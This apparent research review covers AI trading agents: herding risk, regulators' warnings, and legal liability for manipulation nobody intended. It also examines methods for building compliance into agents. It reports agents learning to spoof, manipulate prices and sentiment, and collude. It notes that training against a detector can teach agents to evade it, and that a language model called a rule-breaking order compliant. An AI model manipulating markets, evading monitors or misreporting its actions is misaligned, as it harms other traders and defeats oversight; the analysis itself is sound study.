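Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang that extends these results a little. In it, two Q-learning agents could trigger a speculative attack, in which traders sell a currency until the authorities give up defending its exchange rate. This problem has the same structure as the earlier one, since attacking pays only if the other trader attacks too. However, two agents are a very small market, and they should be able to coordinate more easily than two thousand.

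A price bubble can make a liquidity crisis more likely, because many holders may want to sell once the price stops rising. In Ouyang and Sui's language-model market, the size of the bubbles depended on how the instructions were worded. A template that one platform supplied to thousands of users could therefore push all their agents to trade in the same direction.

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agent with different rewards: a rational arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd follower. They are interested in cryptocurrency markets that set prices with a formula instead of an order book. Their October pilot used hourly data for three cryptocurrencies and two reinforcement-learning methods.

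The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. The herd-followers' behaviour depended mainly on recent losses and on signals from other assets, which suggests how a fall in one cryptocurrency could spread to others. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat types of behaviour differently instead of applying one limit on trading volume to all of them.

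The pilot is limited evidence for that conclusion. The rewards defined the three types of agent, so the experiment can't show that an agent trained on profit would become a herd-follower. If the hourly prices were historical, as seems likely, the experiment also left out the step that turns herding into a crisis, because no agent's sales could have lowered the price for the next agent.

### Evidence that AI traders could calm a market

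Hansen and Lee found some contrary evidence in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve paper. They put language models through a laboratory experiment that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals. Each trader received private information about an asset and could see previous traders' decisions. The language models relied more on their private information than the professionals had and were less likely to follow the crowd.

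However, the models could be led to herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them towards maximising profit. In such a game it can be rational to follow others who probably know something. The result suggests that language models may be less prone to panic than people, but it is less reassuring about models told to maximise profit.

There is also evidence that automation makes markets more liquid on ordinary days. Meng and Chen accept that AI can reduce trading costs and improve prices when adoption is moderate and the systems are not too similar, and cite a 2011 study of algorithmic trading by Hendershott and colleagues. That study is too old to be strong evidence about learning agents. Average trading costs can also fall even if crises get worse, because a market can have slightly narrower spreads on most days and still have no buyers for an hour during a crisis.

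The International Monetary Fund said in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that AI could deepen liquidity and improve risk management, but could also make markets faster and more volatile under stress. It noted that some funds that used AI to choose their holdings traded more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020. This is consistent with herding, but funds with human managers also had good reasons to trade in the first weeks of the pandemic.

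### How officials expect a crisis to unfold

In October 2025, Hall told a British parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he named two things to watch: herding and closer links between important markets, such as the UK government bond market.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. The last two dangers correspond to herding and to market makers withdrawing, and the multiplier example suggests they would do the most damage together.

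The Bank's Financial Policy Committee gave a fuller account later that month, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee said that if many agents responded to similar information or interacted across institutions, deposits and investments could move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of liquidity. It noted that this could happen even if every agent did what its designers intended.

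The committee said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It also said that hedge funds had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by reducing their borrowing, a familiar kind of amplification. The effects on other markets were limited. The episode did not require AI, so agents that sold under pressure would add to an existing weakness.

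Officials elsewhere also expect trouble from agents that manage ordinary people's money. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs, and that herd-like trading and self-learning algorithms could disrupt markets. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's central bank, said in October that he expects customers' agents to move money in response to smaller differences in what institutions offer.

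We can put Chia's point in terms of r. Suppose 5% of customers would move their savings for an extra 0.2% interest, but 40% of agents would do so on their customers' behalf. A bank that faced both a rumour and a slightly better offer from a rival would lose deposits much faster if agents managed them. If the bank had to sell bonds to repay depositors, the sales would lower bond prices and put pressure on other banks that held the same bonds.

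These warnings come from people with access to confidential information about firms, but they describe what could happen, not actual cases. The warnings are also less independent of one another than they look, because officials attend the same conferences and read the same research. Barr's speech came days after a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but their worries included cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

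Few firms yet give agents real freedom to act. Business Quarter reports on research that the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all financial services, so the share of firms with autonomous agents in trading could be lower or higher.

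The Bank of England is testing this danger in simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that they would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In Project Logos, a collaboration with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. If Anand and colleagues are right, the results will depend heavily on which agents the Bank of England chooses. Q-learners might pull out of a sound fund after a little bad luck, while language models might disagree until an alarming signal led them to the same decision.

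## Who is liable when an agent manipulates and no person intended it?

In the United States, it may be that nobody is liable for the manipulation itself, because most rules against it require that someone intended it or at least ignored an obvious risk. In the European Union and Britain, a regulator can fine a firm for orders that mislead the market even if nobody meant them to. All three jurisdictions also require firms to supervise their algorithms, and a firm can break those rules through carelessness alone.

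### What American law requires a person to have intended

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main statute for futures and other derivatives, has prohibited spoofing since 2010. Spoofing means making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the agency would apply this rule. According to the passage Byrd quotes from it, reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that an agent's inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation.

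Some commenters asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent as well, but it refused. It therefore has to prove that a trader meant to cancel the order, but not that the trader wanted to move the price.

The same section of the Act also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price. If an agent learned to push a closing price, the CFTC could use this rule without proving that anyone intended it.

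Two broader CFTC rules cover manipulation. Rule 180.1 prohibits manipulative schemes that a person carries out intentionally or recklessly, and Rule 180.2 prohibits manipulating prices directly (LexBlog, *Agents at the Gate*, 2026). Both rules assume a person with the required state of mind.

For shares, section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits trading that moves the price if its purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit manipulative and deceptive schemes. Both require scienter, an intent to deceive or manipulate, although most federal appeals courts also accept severe recklessness.

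The SEC could bring one kind of claim without proving intent, because parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers fraud in the sale of securities, require only negligence. The SEC would still have to show that the agent's orders operated as a fraud on the people who bought from it, and it is unclear how a court would apply that test to a strategy nobody designed.

### How a court inferred intent from a program

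Prosecutors can rarely prove directly what a trader was thinking. In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing under the 2010 rule. Much of the evidence of intent came from the design of a computer program.

Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. In one round of copper trading, his program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, just above the market. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and another trader bought the five contracts. The program next bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed offers to sell 184 contracts above that price. It bought its five contracts and immediately cancelled the large offers.

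The round took about two-thirds of a second. If the prices are in hundredths of a cent per pound and each contract covers 25,000 pounds, the round earned $62.50. Coscia repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

The prosecution had evidence that Coscia never meant the large orders to trade. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as one was partly filled, or once the small order had traded completely. On one exchange, about 52% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.5% of his large ones.

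Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, and that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court answered that a lawful trader cancels an order in response to a later event, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to trade. Coscia's program also cancelled orders when certain conditions arose, but one of those conditions was that the order had started to trade, and the jury could infer his intent from that. He received a three-year prison sentence.

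### What remains when the strategy was learned

In a case about a learning agent, the programmer might testify that the firm asked for profit and never mentioned decoy orders. Nobody would have written the conditions for cancelling an order, which would be stored as entries in a table or as millions of numbers in a neural network. Law360's *Artificial Intent* warned that machine learning could limit what a court can infer about intent, even when the court has the code.

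An agent's trading record could look much like Coscia's. But his 0.5% fill rate was evidence against him partly because he had chosen the rules that produced it. If an agent arrived at the same rate by trial and error, the record would be good evidence of what the agent does but weak evidence of what its owner intended when training began.

Investigators could also run the agent in a simulator and check whether it cancels large bids whenever they are about to trade. That might establish that the bids work as decoys, but not that any person intended them to.

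The most useful evidence would probably be records that show when somebody first noticed the pattern, such as training logs, test results, compliance alerts and messages between staff. A firm that didn't intend to spoof at first may have a much weaker defence once its managers have seen the fill rates and left the agent running. The Seventh Circuit allows prosecutors to prove intent through circumstantial evidence, and continuing to use a program after learning what it does is strong evidence of that kind.

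### European rules that look at the effect

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation instead defines manipulation by an order's actual or likely effect. Under Article 12, a firm manipulates the market if it places an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The same applies if the order holds, or is likely to hold, the price at an artificial level. The article expressly covers placing and cancelling orders through algorithmic strategies.

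A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what anyone at the firm intended. The firm can escape liability by showing that it had a legitimate reason for the order and followed an "accepted market practice", but a national regulator must have formally approved the practice, and few have been approved. A large bid that an agent always cancels would be hard to fit into this exception.

State of mind still affects the punishment. When regulators set a fine, they have to consider how responsible the firm was. A separate EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, but that requirement covers only serious cases where the manipulation was intentional.

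Britain kept the regulation's definition of manipulation when it left the EU, so the Financial Conduct Authority can also fine a firm without proving intent. But a person commits the British criminal offence of creating a misleading impression of a market only if they intended to create that impression.

*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI, leaving wrongdoers with no reason to consider the harm they cause. One likely reason is that manipulation is hard to detect. Under an effect-based rule, a regulator doesn't need to prove intent, but it still has to find the misleading orders among millions that were cancelled innocently.

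### Duties to supervise

A firm can also be liable for how it ran its algorithm, whether or not the trading was manipulative. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers that connect to an exchange to maintain controls reasonably designed to manage financial and regulatory risks. Knight Capital, whose faulty program lost more than $460 million in 2012, paid a $12 million penalty for violating this rule, although nobody at the firm had intended the trades.

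The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a firm for failing to supervise "another person" who commits a violation. If the violation requires intent and no person had any, there may be no violation for the firm to have prevented. The CFTC's supervision rule avoids this gap because it requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC treats a failure to do so as an offence in itself.

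MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective systems and risk controls, and to ensure that nobody can use their systems for market abuse. The detailed rules require testing to ensure that an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way. This is a demanding standard for a learning agent, whose designers train it because they don't know in advance which strategy is best.

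Britain has similar rules. Its regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024 for the control failures behind the mistaken $444 billion order, another case in which nobody intended harm.

### One firm under both systems

Suppose a trading firm trains an agent and rewards it only for profit. The agent learns to place large bids, sell its holdings when the price rises, and cancel the bids. It does this for a month before an exchange notices. Nobody at the firm knew, and nothing in the firm's tests had suggested a problem.

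In an otherwise identical case, a tester reported before the launch that the agent cancelled 99 of every 100 large bids, usually within a second of selling. The managers saw the report, liked the profits and launched the agent anyway. The table gives the likely outcome under the main rules, although it is not settled how any of them applies to learned strategies.

| Rule | State of mind required | Nobody knew | Managers ignored the report |
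|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing rule (futures) | Intent to cancel | Probably not liable | Possibly liable |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 (futures) | Intent or recklessness | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 (shares) | Intent or, in most courts, severe recklessness | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Parts of section 17(a) (shares) | Negligence | Liable only if the firm was careless | Probably liable |
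| US supervision rules | None | Liable only if controls were inadequate | Probably liable |
| EU and UK bans on manipulation | None | Probably liable | Probably liable, with a larger fine |
| EU and UK criminal offences | Usually intent | Not liable | Possibly liable |

The first row is the hardest to decide in the second version. The managers didn't decide to cancel any particular bid, but they knew the agent would cancel nearly all of them. Since the CFTC doesn't have to prove that they wanted to mislead anyone, a jury might treat that knowledge as intent to cancel. The managers could argue that the report described a simulation and that they expected the agent to behave differently in a real market, but this argument would get weaker with each day the agent traded.

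In the first version, a regulator could try to argue that the agent's plan to cancel its orders should count as the firm's intent. But the Act applies to a "person", and a firm's state of mind normally comes from the people who work for it. LexBlog notes that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but that it is unclear how those precedents apply to a system that withdraws orders by its own logic. Scopino, a legal scholar cited by Mizuta, concluded that someone who builds an AI trader without intending manipulation may escape responsibility under American rules.

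The American intent rules also give firms a perverse incentive not to test their agents, because a tester's report is what makes the managers legally reckless. Supervision duties reduce this incentive by making it an offence not to test, but only for the firms they cover.

### Is manipulation law about to fail?

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman think the gap is serious, and their experiment with an agent that learned to move a benchmark is a concrete example. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) argues that the two main requirements of American manipulation law, scienter and a manipulative act, may both be hard to prove when the trader is a learning agent.

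Scienter causes trouble because, in many kinds of manipulation, each trade looks lawful by itself. In the simulation, the benchmark agent bought from willing sellers at prices everyone in the market could see. If a person made the same purchases, their reason for buying would make the purchases unlawful. Without intent, a court has little left to distinguish manipulation from buying shares at unusually high prices.

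Rauterberg adds that the other traders in the simulated market gained from the manipulator's losing trades, so most of them had no reason to report it.

Barr, the first-named of the four, is Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who later warned about bank runs. Fishman (2025) quotes a February 2025 speech in which Barr said that AI agents directed to maximise profits "may converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation". The speech and the paper therefore do not independently support each other.

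Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), put more weight on opacity. They argue that when nobody can explain why an algorithm acted, courts will struggle to establish causation as well as intent. Suppose an agent places a large bid in the same second that good news arrives, and the price rises. Even under an effect-based rule like Europe's, the regulator has to show that the bid was at least likely to mislead, and the firm may be unable to explain what the bid was for.

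Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues more broadly that liability, disclosure and enforcement under American securities law all depend on attributing conduct to human actors (quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). In an article on manipulation from the same series, which Davis Polk also summarises, he argues that agentic AI threatens manipulation law "in a particularly direct way" because the doctrine has always assumed an actor who means to mislead. In September, Joseph Hall (2026) explained that his summer articles had treated a system that develops its own manipulative strategy as a hypothetical.

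Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, quote the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who warn that making liability depend on intention "might immunize the use of AI programs".

The best reply is that firms already have to supervise their algorithms, and that Knight and Citigroup paid large penalties without anyone proving intent. On this view, it hardly matters whether a regulator calls the offence spoofing or bad supervision, as long as the firm pays. A CFTC staff advisory of December 2024 similarly reminded registered firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI. According to LexBlog, however, the advisory did not address how the intent requirements for spoofing and manipulation apply to autonomous systems.

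This reply is convincing for large regulated firms with poor controls, but less so when a firm did everything the rules required and its agent manipulated the market anyway, because adequate controls are then a complete defence to a supervision charge. Many owners of trading agents are also not regulated firms. Even when a regulator does fine a firm for poor supervision, the fine doesn't automatically compensate the traders who lost money, and those who sue under Rule 10b-5 still have to prove scienter.

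### When the owner is a private investor

Robinhood, an American broker popular with private investors, now lets customers connect another company's AI agent to a dedicated account and have it place trades there. LexBlog reports that the customer can approve each trade or let the agent act alone. Robinhood treats the agent's decisions as the customer's own, and its terms make the customer "assume all risk" for the agent's trades.

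According to LexBlog, this suggests that the customer would be responsible even for the agent's legal violations. A contract can decide who bears a trading loss, but it can't supply a missing element of an offence, such as intent. A customer who told an agent to "grow my savings" and went to work did not intend to cancel any orders. The customer also has no compliance department and no general duty to test algorithms.

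Regulators might try to hold liable the software company that built the agent or the broker that connected it. It is unsettled whether either counts as an investment adviser, or whether the software company counts as a broker. LexBlog compares the question to the dispute over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are liable for what users do with it, which led to years of litigation and no definitive answer.

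### The legal status of tacit collusion

Even less law applies to agents that learn to hold back from competing. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that merely observe each other and charge similarly high prices have not made an agreement, and courts have long treated such conduct as lawful. EU competition law likewise requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which means some form of knowing cooperation.

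Goldstein (2026) points out in slides for a European Central Bank forum that authorities detect human collusion by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and that AI may reach the same outcome without them. Two separately trained agents that respond only to market prices do not communicate explicitly or share an intent.

It is easier to bring a case against rivals that use a common supplier. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, in 2024, it alleged that landlords had shared confidential data through the program. Trading firms that gave one vendor their private order data could face a similar claim. The Q-learning agents that Dou and colleagues studied, however, were connected only by trading in the same market.

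A European regulator might instead use the part of the Market Abuse Regulation that covers artificial prices. That part would fit this case poorly, because a cautious agent's orders are all genuine, and it would be hard to define an artificial spread without including market makers who quote wide spreads because they fear losses.

### Strict liability, negligence or named managers

The most specific American reform proposal is the FAIRR Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the scienter requirement for people who deploy AI and made them liable for the AI's violations of securities law, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent those violations. It did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

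Rauterberg describes the result as essentially a negligence standard. Unlike ordinary negligence, where a regulator usually has to prove that a firm was careless, an exception of this kind would probably require the firm to prove that it was careful. This seems sensible, since the firm holds the training records.

A calculation shows how the standards change a firm's incentives. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of learning to manipulate and causing $10 million of harm. Testing costs $200,000 and cuts the chance to 2%. This prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to test. Assume a regulator catches one case in four, and a liable firm pays for the full harm.

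| Standard | Firm's expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | $0 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Negligence | $250,000 | $200,000 |

Under the intent standard, the firm saves money by not testing. Under strict liability, it is indifferent to testing, because it still pays for harm that testing fails to prevent. Only a negligence standard gives it a clear reason to test. However, strict liability makes the firm bear some of the remaining risk, which gives it a reason to ask whether the agent is worth running at all. Critics object that strict liability would punish firms for conduct they could not have foreseen and discourage useful innovation.

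If the regulator caught only one case in ten, the expected cost without testing would fall to $100,000 under either strict liability or negligence, and the firm would not test. A larger fine could correct this. So could a direct duty to test, because an inspector can check whether a firm ran its tests even if nobody detects the manipulation. Rauterberg expects the law to move in this direction, with more rules set in advance, lower penalties and less attention to intent. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* (2025) reports that Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, also wants to strengthen existing enforcement, with help from private firms.

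British regulators can already penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the area they run and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job. A manager may not understand why a neural network cancelled a bid, but they can find out whether anyone tested the network and who has the authority to switch it off. The closest American equivalent is narrower, requiring the chief executive of a broker with market access to certify each year that its controls comply with the SEC's rule.

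According to Davis Polk, Joseph Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to settle the law case by case, as it did with cryptocurrency. A new statute would have to define who counts as the person deploying an agent. If that person is the Robinhood customer, "reasonable steps" can't mean much more than reading the warnings and setting a spending limit. The company that built the agent could test it once for all its users, so making that company liable would probably prevent more manipulation at a lower cost.

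## Can the law be built into an agent's reward or training?

Some of the law can be built in. A designer can prevent an agent from exceeding a numerical limit, such as a maximum order size, and in simulations this can be done with very little loss to the agent. Manipulation is much harder to rule out, because nobody has an exact test for it. The most direct attempt, by Byrd, used a spoofing detector to guide agents. The agents set off the detector far less often, but traders who read the order book still lost heavily to them.

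Designers have four main methods. They can remove actions, subtract a penalty from the reward, set a limit on expected violations, or steer the agent's choices with a detector.

### Removing actions

The simplest method is to choose only among permitted actions:

action = the a in A_allowed(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

where A_allowed(s) is the set of actions the designer permits in state s. The designer has to know, before an order goes out, whether it would break the rule.

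Byrd's restricted agent is an extreme case, since a ban on all waiting bids prevents market making as well as spoofing. A narrower ban has to depend on the situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks the dangerous ones. The software needs a model of the environment and a precise description of the outcome to avoid, which in one example is an agent stepping into lava on a small grid. Nobody has a comparably precise description of market manipulation, or a complete model of how other traders respond.

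Numerical limits suit this method better. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained an agent to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. A program they call a shield corrected each order before it reached the market:

quantity sent = min(quantity chosen, α × market volume)

lowest price accepted = max(price chosen, (1 − β) × best bid)

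α was 10% in the main test, and β is a small percentage such as 0.5%. The shield needs only the best bid and an estimate of the volume on each exchange.

Over 100 test days, the shielded agent never broke a limit, and its selling cost averaged 2.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An unshielded agent broke the limits 1.7 times a day and had a selling cost of 2.05 basis points, but the difference in cost could easily be chance. Halving the volume cap to 5% raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points.

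The zero violations follow from the design, since the shield changed any order that would have broken a limit. The more useful finding is that the shield had a low cost. But these limits would not have prevented the flash crash of May 2010. The selling algorithm aimed for 9% of recent volume, within the 10% cap, and the price limit moves down with the best bid, so it allows selling throughout a steady fall.

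*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) goes further and proposes that software prove that each order satisfies the firm's limits. It argues against using a second language model as the filter, because one that blocks 99.9% of forbidden orders still lets one in a thousand through. But a proof covers only the rule as written. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *TradeGauntlet* that a filter that checks each order separately may reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price.

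### Penalties and limits on expected violations

A penalty leaves the action available but makes it less attractive. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the usual formula:

r′ = r − λ × c

where c measures the violation and λ is its price. The designer has to be able to measure c during training and choose a λ large enough to outweigh the gain. Subtracting an expected fine from the reward is one example.

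Borjigin and He's tests show that penalties in training can fail to teach an agent to stay within limits without enforcement. Their unshielded agent was penalised for violations throughout its training and still committed 1.7 a day. In another test, they switched off the shield halfway through a run. When trading became busy, the agent raised its sales to about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the old cap.

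It is often easier to say how many violations are acceptable than to choose a price for each. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from that number. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total of violations (both discounted over time), and d is the limit. The designer has to know d and, again, how to measure a violation.

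One common solution adjusts λ automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Suppose each spoofing attempt earns 20, the agent makes 500 attempts a day whenever they are profitable, and the limit is one a day. If λ starts at zero and training raises it by 0.01 for each attempt above the limit, it reaches 19.96 after four days. Spoofing is still slightly profitable, so the agent continues for a fifth day, which raises λ to 24.95 and makes spoofing unprofitable. By then the agent has made 2,500 attempts. These would be harmless in a simulator, but on a live exchange each one could be an offence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning and are no substitute for a hard filter.

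Achiam and colleagues developed a method that stays close to the limit throughout training. They prove that after each update

J_C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much one update can change the policy, γ is the discount, and ε is the largest expected effect on violations, in any state, of letting the new policy choose the next action. The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, it allows 14 violations more than the limit.

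The limit also applies to an average, so an agent allowed one violation a day could commit none for 99 days and 100 on the next. Setting d to zero would rule this out in theory, but training can only estimate the average from the days the agent has experienced.

### Byrd's guided agents

All these methods need a way to recognise a violation. For spoofing, Byrd used his detector's output, a number between 0 and 1 written as Θ below. A designer using this method needs labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour to train the detector.

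He tried two kinds of guidance. The first reduces the reward whenever the agent closes a profitable position:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $100 with a reading of 0.8 therefore counts as only $20.

The second leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each choice, the program adds every possible action to the recent history in turn and calculates the reading Θ(a) that the action would cause. The probability of choosing action a is then proportional to

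exp( Q(s, a) × [1 − Θ(a)] )

Suppose the table entry is 3 for placing a bid and 2 for doing nothing. Without guidance, the agent places the bid 73% of the time. With guidance, this falls to 20% if the bid would cause a reading of 0.8 and doing nothing would cause a reading of zero.

The table gives average daily profits in dollars. The unguided agent's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its reading is an average over all six order sizes.

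| Agent | Reading | Agent's profit | Fast trader nearest the exchange | Each other fast trader | Each valuation trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Unguided | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Guided through the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −10,882 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 |
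| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. They earned about forty times as much as the honest strategy and avoided the unguided agent's rare catastrophic losses. Guidance also reduced the damage to others, cutting the average loss for nine of the ten fast traders by almost 90% compared with the unguided agent.

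### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Those nine traders, who relied on the order book, still lost about $84,000 a day each to the agent guided through its choices, about fifty times the $1,654 they lost alongside the honest strategy. The reading was 95% lower than with the fixed spoofing strategy, but the traders' losses were only about 50% lower. A low reading therefore does not show that manipulation stopped.

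Some of the losses may have come from lawful trading. The guided agents could leave bids waiting in the order book, which the honest strategy never did, and a large genuine bid also affects traders who read the book. It would help to know how often the guided agents' bids traded, which is the kind of evidence that counted against Coscia, or how a second detector using different information would have scored them. Byrd's published results include neither.

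The final detector used only two facts about each message: whether it was an order or a cancellation, and whether it concerned buying or selling. An agent might lower the detector's reading by changing the pattern of its messages while its bids still misled people. More generally, training against a detector can teach an agent to avoid detection. Byrd accepts that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together.

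The formulas also have weaknesses. Multiplying a profit by 1 − Θ never makes it negative, so profitable spoofing never scores worse than doing nothing. If we applied the unguided agent's average Θ to its average profit, the agent would still score about $15,100, or 29 times the honest strategy's $517. Θ would have to exceed 0.99 for the honest strategy to score higher.

The second formula works as intended only when the table entries are positive. Suppose a suspicious action has an entry of −3 and an innocent one −2. A reading of 0.8 changes the suspicious action's value from −3 to −0.6, so the agent's probability of choosing it rises from 27% to 80%. Subtracting a multiple of the reading, as an ordinary penalty does, would avoid both problems.

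Warlick (2024), mentored by Byrd, extended the work in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* and found that agents using a neural network also learned to spoof, though they often learned to profit without it. A single agent's history may also be too narrow to reveal manipulation. If several agents share their plans and use separate connections to the exchange, their combined orders can form a pattern that none of their individual histories shows. An outsider who doesn't know which connections belong together would have to test the possible combinations, and 1,000 connections contain more than 8 trillion groups of five. A firm knows which agents are its own, so it could at least train them on a reading of their combined orders.

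### Why rules on manipulation resist coding

In Byrd's example of spoofing, an agent buys shares, places three bids just below the market, sells the shares and cancels the bids. The same eight actions can occur in an innocent order: the agent places a bid and cancels it, sells shares, places two more bids, buys shares and cancels the two bids. Every action is lawful by itself, so a filter that checks one order at a time would not reject any of them.

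American spoofing law depends on whether the trader placed an order already intending to cancel it, and the list of orders doesn't record that intention. Europe's effect-based rule doesn't require intent, but a programmer would still have to define when an order is likely to mislead, which depends on how other traders would interpret it.

Regulators and courts make these judgements case by case, often years after the trades, which is too late to correct an agent during training. Their decisions also provide few examples to learn from. The CFTC had 16 cases in 2020, while Byrd's simulated data contains 84,666 labelled spoofing sequences. A developer can simulate as many examples as they like, but a detector trained on them learns the developer's definition of spoofing, which may differ from a court's.

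Some manipulation happens partly outside the order book. In a later experiment, Byrd let an agent post on social media, and it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. A cap on order size or a detector that reads only orders would miss this. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated market where agents launched an asset, promoted it and sold their holdings. A filter on individual transactions intervened most strongly against suspected pump-and-dumps, but it did not block most of the events in the pattern and did not cover the agents' messages.

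### Written instructions for language-model agents

A language model can read a rule in ordinary words, so its owner could include the law in its instructions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReguSim* with several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each model received a market's rules and made 30 trading decisions. One set of rules, for example, banned trades at prices more than 10% away from the previous day's close. Software checked each order and rejected those that broke a rule.

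On average, 8.0% of Astra's orders broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 11.8% of Kimi's. Astra's lower rate may be misleading, because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those sessions counted as zero violations. If we leave out sessions without orders, roughly 13% to 14% of each model's orders broke a rule.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary market, because Luo and colleagues added two price jumps of about 15% to test the price limits. The models also lacked some of the information they needed, such as how many shares they had bought that day. But in a smaller comparison, when they were given this information, the software still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's. Both figures include orders that failed for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of cash.

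The rest of the prompt may matter as much as the rules. The software rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders when the prompt told Astra to trade aggressively, and 3.2% when it told Astra to trade conservatively. For Kimi the figures were 28.8% and 9.0%. The price paths also differed between these groups, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wording. In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding" the 10% limit, then tried to sell at that price and described the order as compliant.

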